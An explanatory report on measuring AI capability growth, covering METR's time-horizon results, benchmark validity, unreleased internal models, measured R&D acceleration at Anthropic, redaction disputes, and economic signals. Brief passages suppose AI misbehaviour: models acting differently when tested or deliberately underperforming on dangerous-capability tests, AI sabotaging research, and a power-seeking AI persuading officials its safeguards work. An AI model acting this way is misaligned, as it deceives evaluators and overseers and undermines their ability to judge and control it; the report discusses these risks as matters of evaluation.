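METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended.

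Progress remained fast on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling about every 110 days. That rate is between the January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so growth continued at roughly the recent pace but doesn't seem to have sped up.

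Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but the METR staff who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

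This difference probably comes in part from how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so a benchmark made only of them will tend to measure the abilities that are improving fastest.

AI judgment may not stay weak. The ratings went from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year, but no one can calculate a doubling time from ratings like these, so the warning-time formula can't be used. Faisal noted that METR had only a few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new set were estimates. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was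 not surprised by the results, but thought researchers still had much more work to do.

These judgment tasks matter because an AI that can write code but can't choose a promising research question still needs people to direct its research. If models learn to make such choices well, AI progress could speed up, and METR's time horizons might not show the change until afterwards.

### Are the tasks realistic?

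The most common criticism of the chart is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks come with clear instructions, while most jobs depend on other people, earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project well. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

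Naam (2026), an author and investor, tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. According to Faisal, Naam estimated that the time horizon on real work at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

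Those estimates are Naam's inferences from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and not METR measurements. Naam acknowledged an objection that this index may not be the ideal measure. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, so at least part of the gap is real.

The gap matters less for warning time if real-world ability grows at the same rate as ability on METR's tasks. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so real-world ability would stay 18 months behind. However, Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, METR's chart will make AI that can do real work seem closer than it is, but four months of data from one company is not much evidence for a different long-term trend.

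METR replied that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the time horizons were very different. A critic in Transformer answered that many of the benchmarks for those fields also use estimated human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train their models intensively for all of these benchmarks. If the critic is right, agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence that any of them is accurate. Tests built from real work avoid some of these problems. The Remote Labor Index, for example, uses paid freelance projects.

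How realistic the tasks need to be depends on what an official is worried about. METR's tasks are a poor guide to whether AI could replace a department's staff, but they may be a better guide to whether it could carry out cyberattacks, since an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, much like a task in METR's tests.

### Is human time a good scale?

Critics also object that AI capability has no scale with equal units, as temperature does. On a benchmark, a rise from 50% to 60% might need only a small adjustment, while the next ten points need a breakthrough. A higher score shows that a model is better at the test, but not how much its ability has grown.

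Time horizons can also be misleading, even though being measured in hours makes them look more like a real scale. Nobody has shown that capability is proportional to either hours or their logarithm. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, Opus 4.6 would have added more than all earlier AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is a little over one doubling, compared with more than six from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

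Combining benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. Ho and colleagues place many benchmarks on a common scale so researchers can keep tracking progress after any one benchmark saturates. Their method assumes that a score depends on the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, and that this relationship has the same S-shape for every benchmark. A different shape might fit the scores just as well but give different distances between models.

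METR's formula has the same structure, with log2 h as capability and log2 t as difficulty. It assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time but increased almost steadily elsewhere. It is therefore much easier for AI to progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

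GPT-4 was near the start of this easy stretch, with a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in the January data, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may reflect the scale. But growth was also fast beyond that stretch. The time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 that November, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. Two models can't establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that the easy stretch doesn't explain the recent pace.

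The choice of scale matters for predicting when AI will first complete a month-long software task, because a forecaster has to assume that progress is regular on one scale or another. The date itself is the same whether the chart uses hours, doublings or any other scale that keeps tasks in the same order.

METR also treats its figures for how long tasks take people as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November to allow for failed attempts, estimated times and small numbers of attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves were much less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

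The doubling time stays the same if every human time is wrong by the same factor, because every time horizon is then wrong by that factor too. The line on the logarithmic chart moves up or down, but its slope doesn't change. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts. Those experts would finish sooner than a typical professional, so long tasks would look shorter than they should, and AI's time horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

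### When the score misrepresents the model

A model's score can also be too high or too low for its real ability. One cause is contamination, where the training data includes the test questions or their answers, so the model can recall a solution instead of working one out. To guard against this, METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests open-source models only through computing providers that agree not to keep the data. Developers can still train on similar tasks, which could raise scores more than it improves the model's other work.

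The scaffold can also affect the result. METR switched to a new testing system in January and ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old system and 6 with the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of these differences were due to chance, but two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old system. An evaluator who uses a poor scaffold may miss abilities that customers later discover.

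Models may also behave differently when something in a task reveals that it is a test. Training could produce a model that behaves well on tests and worse in ordinary use. It could also produce one that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, perhaps because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. METR's calculation assumes that the model is trying to succeed. Running each task six times reduces the effect of luck but would not reveal a model that held back every time. Since contamination makes AI look more capable and deliberate failure makes it look less so, officials can't allow for both by adding a safety margin in one direction.

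### What an official can read off the chart

An official can use the chart to compare public models on software tasks and to estimate roughly when AI will be able to do longer ones. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, AI needs another 2.1 doublings to reach 167 hours, the length of the month-long tasks in the earlier example. At the November pace, that would take a little over seven months from Astra's release. If the true time horizon is 2.3 times higher or lower, the date moves about four months earlier or later. The official could reasonably plan for AI to reach that level between three months and a year after the release, provided the trend continues.

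The chart can't show whether the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable statistical models of the January data. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

The estimate also doesn't show when AI will do such tasks dependably, since a model still fails half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon. It covers only publicly available models, and METR doesn't test all of those. Its website has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR has examined unpublished evidence at one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but a company's best internal model doesn't normally appear on the chart. If internal models are 3.6 months ahead of public ones, the most capable AI has about twice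 the time horizon that officials can see.

If the line on the chart stops rising, officials should find out how many tasks the best model failed. If it failed many, progress on that kind of task has probably slowed. If it failed only a few, METR has run out of hard tasks, and AI may be improving as fast as before.

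## What happens inside the companies before outsiders know

Developers use new models themselves before releasing them, and never release some of them. Someone who tests every public model can therefore still underestimate what AI can do.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report describing an unreleased system it called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so nobody could have learned of it from the company's product launches. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 may have been ordinary for the company. It was still a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though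 a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

At the same time, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it announced that it would release Astra broadly soon, but that only trusted testers would get the strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. So even after a launch, the public may be using a restricted version.

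By late November the gap was large at both companies. Mills reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers there, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Some insiders want to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for fields such as science and mathematics. The public would then see some of what these models produce but couldn't test them. Mills's sources were anonymous and gave no scores, so we can't convert "far more powerful" into months of progress.

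Developers can also get more out of the same model by using more computing power to run it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who put the difference at about 10,000 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Wildeford's figure is a rough guess from a social media post, but a company with its own data centres can clearly use more computing power than most of its customers.

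Tests run just before a release miss whatever a model does during months of internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that such testing is inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public has it.

### The sign that matters most

AI R&D acceleration happens when AI systems speed up AI research. It matters more than any single new ability because it can shorten the doubling time and therefore the warning time. The effect could build on itself, since a better model can do more of the work on its successor.

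Outsiders see this acceleration late. Researchers may notice within weeks that they are getting more done, but outsiders can't test the result until the company has built a better model and released it. Testers then need several such models to tell a steeper trend from one unusually good release. If a company released a model every six months, testers would have only two or three models showing the new trend after a year.

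Public data in 2026 left it unclear whether AI progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz wrote that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable. Revenue data was also ambiguous. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies was growing faster each year. But Anthropic had been growing much faster than OpenAI for some time, so its rising share would lift the combined growth rate even if neither company's growth sped up.

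Specialists also underestimated how much AI progress would speed up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected it to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### Fourteen ways to measure it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this.

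| Source of the data | Measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; how often a company's oversight systems would catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the fall in computing power needed for a given score |
| Surveys | How much faster staff think AI makes them; how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions |
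| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI-generated work with defects; incidents in which AI subverted research |
| Company records | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

Computing's share of research spending is the simplest of these measures to calculate. If a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers, computing accounts for 75%. If computing rises to $9 billion and spending on researchers stays the same, the share rises to 90%. That might mean that AI is doing work people used to do, or that chips have become more expensive. Falling headcount is another possible sign of automation, and it leaves fewer people to check what the AI produces.

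Several of the measures concern this problem of checking. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They recommend reading the measures together, since none is reliable on its own. If AI becomes more involved in important decisions while defects in its work increase, for example, that is more worrying than either change alone.

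The companies hold almost all of this data. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders working from public sources start with only two of the measures, the number of researchers and how computing power is divided. For some of the others, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. METR had asked the US government in March 2025 to measure research automation inside leading developers.

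The figures companies volunteer are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

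Surveys have similar problems. When Anthropic published a survey suggesting a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support its case. The staff survey was one weakness, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it completely.

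### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR later got a much closer look at how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff investigated from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

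Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews. Anthropic did disclose when each model became available to most employees, which let METR place models the public never saw on the same timeline as released ones.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

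The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size. If the doubling time shrank in proportion, the 31-month warning in the earlier example would fall to 28 months at an estimate of 1.1 and to 11 months at 2.9.

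Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The lower figure may also help explain why METR's time horizons for public models, published two weeks later, showed no obvious acceleration. But the two results come from different tests, and only the Anthropic assessment included unreleased models.

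### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

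The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1, or 40% of all current progress. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress may take a speed-up of roughly this size. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

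The argument starts from the two sources of better AI, which are more training compute and better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

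rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for methods improving only twice as fast, which gives a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour over time. Cotra therefore estimates, with great uncertainty, that about ten times as much labour is needed.

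This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak evidence. The polls were casual, and Cotra's answer depends heavily on weighting labour and computing equally. If labour counted for 70% and computing for 30%, tripling the rate would take less than five times as much labour.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. However, most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI has been weaker at the judgment that research also requires. Such qualifications can easily fail to reach the public. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)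 stated without qualification that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

### What Anthropic published and what METR saw

Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. According to Cotra, a model meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

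In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one could easily have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than it was.

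In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At the pace METR measured that month, time horizons double about every 110 days, so the public learned of the possible crossing roughly one doubling after that July date.

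That same week, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

The public could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would most need these parts to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

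METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

### Who approves publication

The terms of METR's work have varied from one project to the next.

| METR publication in 2026 | What METR could examine | The developers' power over publication | What they withheld |
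|---|---|---|---|
| May report on four developers | Their most capable internal models and non-public information | To approve which non-public evidence appeared | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it |
| October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, without use of unreleased models | To redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

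METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. According to the report, each company provided METR with its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over that version, as METR explained in a post reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

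Anthropic could have stopped publication of the October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said that the company made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

A developer's formal powers therefore don't reliably predict how much it will withhold. Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing, perhaps because a short review of one document contained little a competitor could use. The November assessment, by contrast, dealt with how the company does its research.

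All of these arrangements were voluntary. METR can study only the companies that give it access, and the companies it evaluates also give it free use of their models. In October, METR proposed ways to keep the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. It also published an approach to transparency that month, which allowed it to tell readers in November whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

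### Should the evidence be public?

In September, Cotra (2026) made a broader case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Many people were then discussing how outside evaluators could verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thought this was premature because the claims were too vague to confirm or refute, and there was no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Cotra argued that evaluators should first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could draw their own conclusions from the evidence.

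Openness would let developers learn from each other's safety work. Cotra says that social and legal obstacles make it very difficult for competitors to exchange detailed information privately, so they mostly learn from what others publish. Openness would also let scientists outside the industry help set safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do. Finally, published evidence would let people judge whether an evaluator investigated properly or was too friendly to the company, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

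Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out, because their time is limited and companies have intellectual property to protect. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face hack described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

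This argument for secrecy is stronger for AI research than it would be in most industries. If the danger is that AI progress is speeding up, an explanation of how one company sped up could help the others do the same. The first benefit Cotra describes also depends on competitors being able to copy what they read, which is good for safety methods but dangerous for methods that accelerate research.

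Security is another reason for companies to limit what they share, since every outside organisation that holds confidential material is one more target for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

Neither argument justifies keeping everything secret. Rivals can learn very little about how a company built a model from its benchmark scores or the date employees began using it. METR published its 1.9 estimate without revealing Anthropic's methods. The evidence behind the 80% estimate may be harder to separate from those methods, so giving officials confidential access to such evidence may be more realistic than publishing it. The public also can't tell whether a particular redaction prevents a dangerous acceleration elsewhere or just protects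 Anthropic's lead, because the redaction hides the information needed to judge.

### Employees as a channel

Employees can tell the public about an internal model before a company or an evaluator publishes a report. Mills's article relied on employees, some of whom said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some of whom feared that they would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

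Others have spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported. The day before, Fortune (2026) had published a similar warning, with the added claim that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

These accounts reach the public quickly, but they are hard to evaluate. Employees usually can't publish the scores or documents behind their warnings, and they disagree with each other. Some of Mills's sources thought the companies could learn to control their most advanced models, while others wanted training to stop. Worried people may also be more likely than others to contact a journalist.

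Employees who speak to outsiders can also lose their jobs, whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

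Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. Even if the company had a legitimate reason to enforce its rules, the dismissals could still have discouraged other employees from speaking. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already chilled open disagreement about safety.

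The evaluator METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain the company's internal figures, and even then the evidence was open to several interpretations. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may not find out which records to ask for.

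## Signs in the economy and in markets

Companies can keep their models and research data private, but they would struggle to hide AI that does a large share of the world's work. Customers would pay for it, employers would hire fewer people, and output would rise. Governments already collect statistics on all three, so they might notice fast AI progress without help from the developers.

### Christiano and Kokotajlo on output

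Christiano expects the economic effects to be unmistakable. If takeoff is slow in his sense, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, which is comparable to the roughly $30 trillion a year that the entire US economy produces.

Christiano also treats revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think AI's annual revenue before takeoff could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. They would give revenue a 4/6 chance of passing $1 billion, while people who expect a slow takeoff would be nearly certain of it. Once revenue passes $1 billion, the odds should therefore shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, the total shift is a factor of 3.

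One objection is that the fast-takeoff view is about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and implies nothing about what today's products earn. Christiano replied that if today's kind of AI transforms the economy first, the takeoff is slow, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect the economic impact of earlier systems to stay below some limit. That seems right, but the limit could be several trillion dollars, in which case revenue in the tens of billions is weak evidence against a fast takeoff.

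AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic output is a poor indicator because the point of no return could come before growth speeds up. AI capabilities would cause both, but after different delays. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and make AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. But an AI that advised a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day, and an AI seeking power might only need to persuade officials that its safeguards worked and its critics were paranoid. Kokotajlo cites the historical example of European states, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although growth in world output didn't pick up much until about 1850.

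Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was fast for the time, and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano also argued that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a much better one arrived.

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree mainly about which delay is longer, and history can't settle that for AI. But Kokotajlo also thought that accelerating growth could be hard to recognize, which matters even if Christiano is right. If US output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, at about 10% growth a year, he thought economists could still respectably attribute the faster growth to recovery and noise until about the fifth year of the second doubling.

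### Productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. The US government publishes a first estimate about five weeks after each quarter ends and revises it a month later. On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Growth over the whole year was only 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

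The revision was larger than the effect many economists are looking for. Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, not to the 10% some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He told Feng (2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI Really Raised Productivity?") that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

Even a clear rise in productivity wouldn't show that AI was responsible. US productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the improvement probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites Federal Reserve research that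 attributes much of it to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

Comparing industries is a better test. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest watching for a widening gap between industries that AI affects heavily, such as finance, and those it affects little, such as construction. In July they found faster growth in the more affected industries but no clear change in the pattern over time. By October, FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) showed productivity in that sector growing much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy, which the national total alone would not have revealed.

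These figures are also old relative to the pace of AI progress. The December revision came 16 weeks after the middle of the third quarter, and METR's time horizons double in about that time.

### Jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their August 2025 study of AI and employment, the best known on the subject. They used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

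Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4%. The gap among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring and appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect than the payroll data. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the update, they added that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

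Other researchers found no effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared unemployment in summer 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers from Yale's Budget Lab described a broadly stable labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Budget Lab's October 2026 analysis also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

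These results conflict less than they seem to, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't counted as employed in an exposed occupation or as unemployed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggested that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring, which attracts less attention than layoffs. Slower hiring could also escape official monitoring. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, follow AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims, but people who have never been hired usually can't claim.

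Headlines about jobs were reassuring. US employers added 165,000 jobs in October (PBS News, *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns*, 2026). The expected wave of AI layoffs did not come in 2026, although Goldman Sachs considers it delayed (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026).

Call centres might show an earlier effect, since chatbots can do much of the work. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries. But the Philippine industry association reported that its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so some of the work may have moved instead of disappearing. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the effect was less than 2% a year.

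### Paid work that AI can complete

The Remote Labor Index measures what paid work AI could do, whether or not anyone is using it for that work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, then counted how often evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

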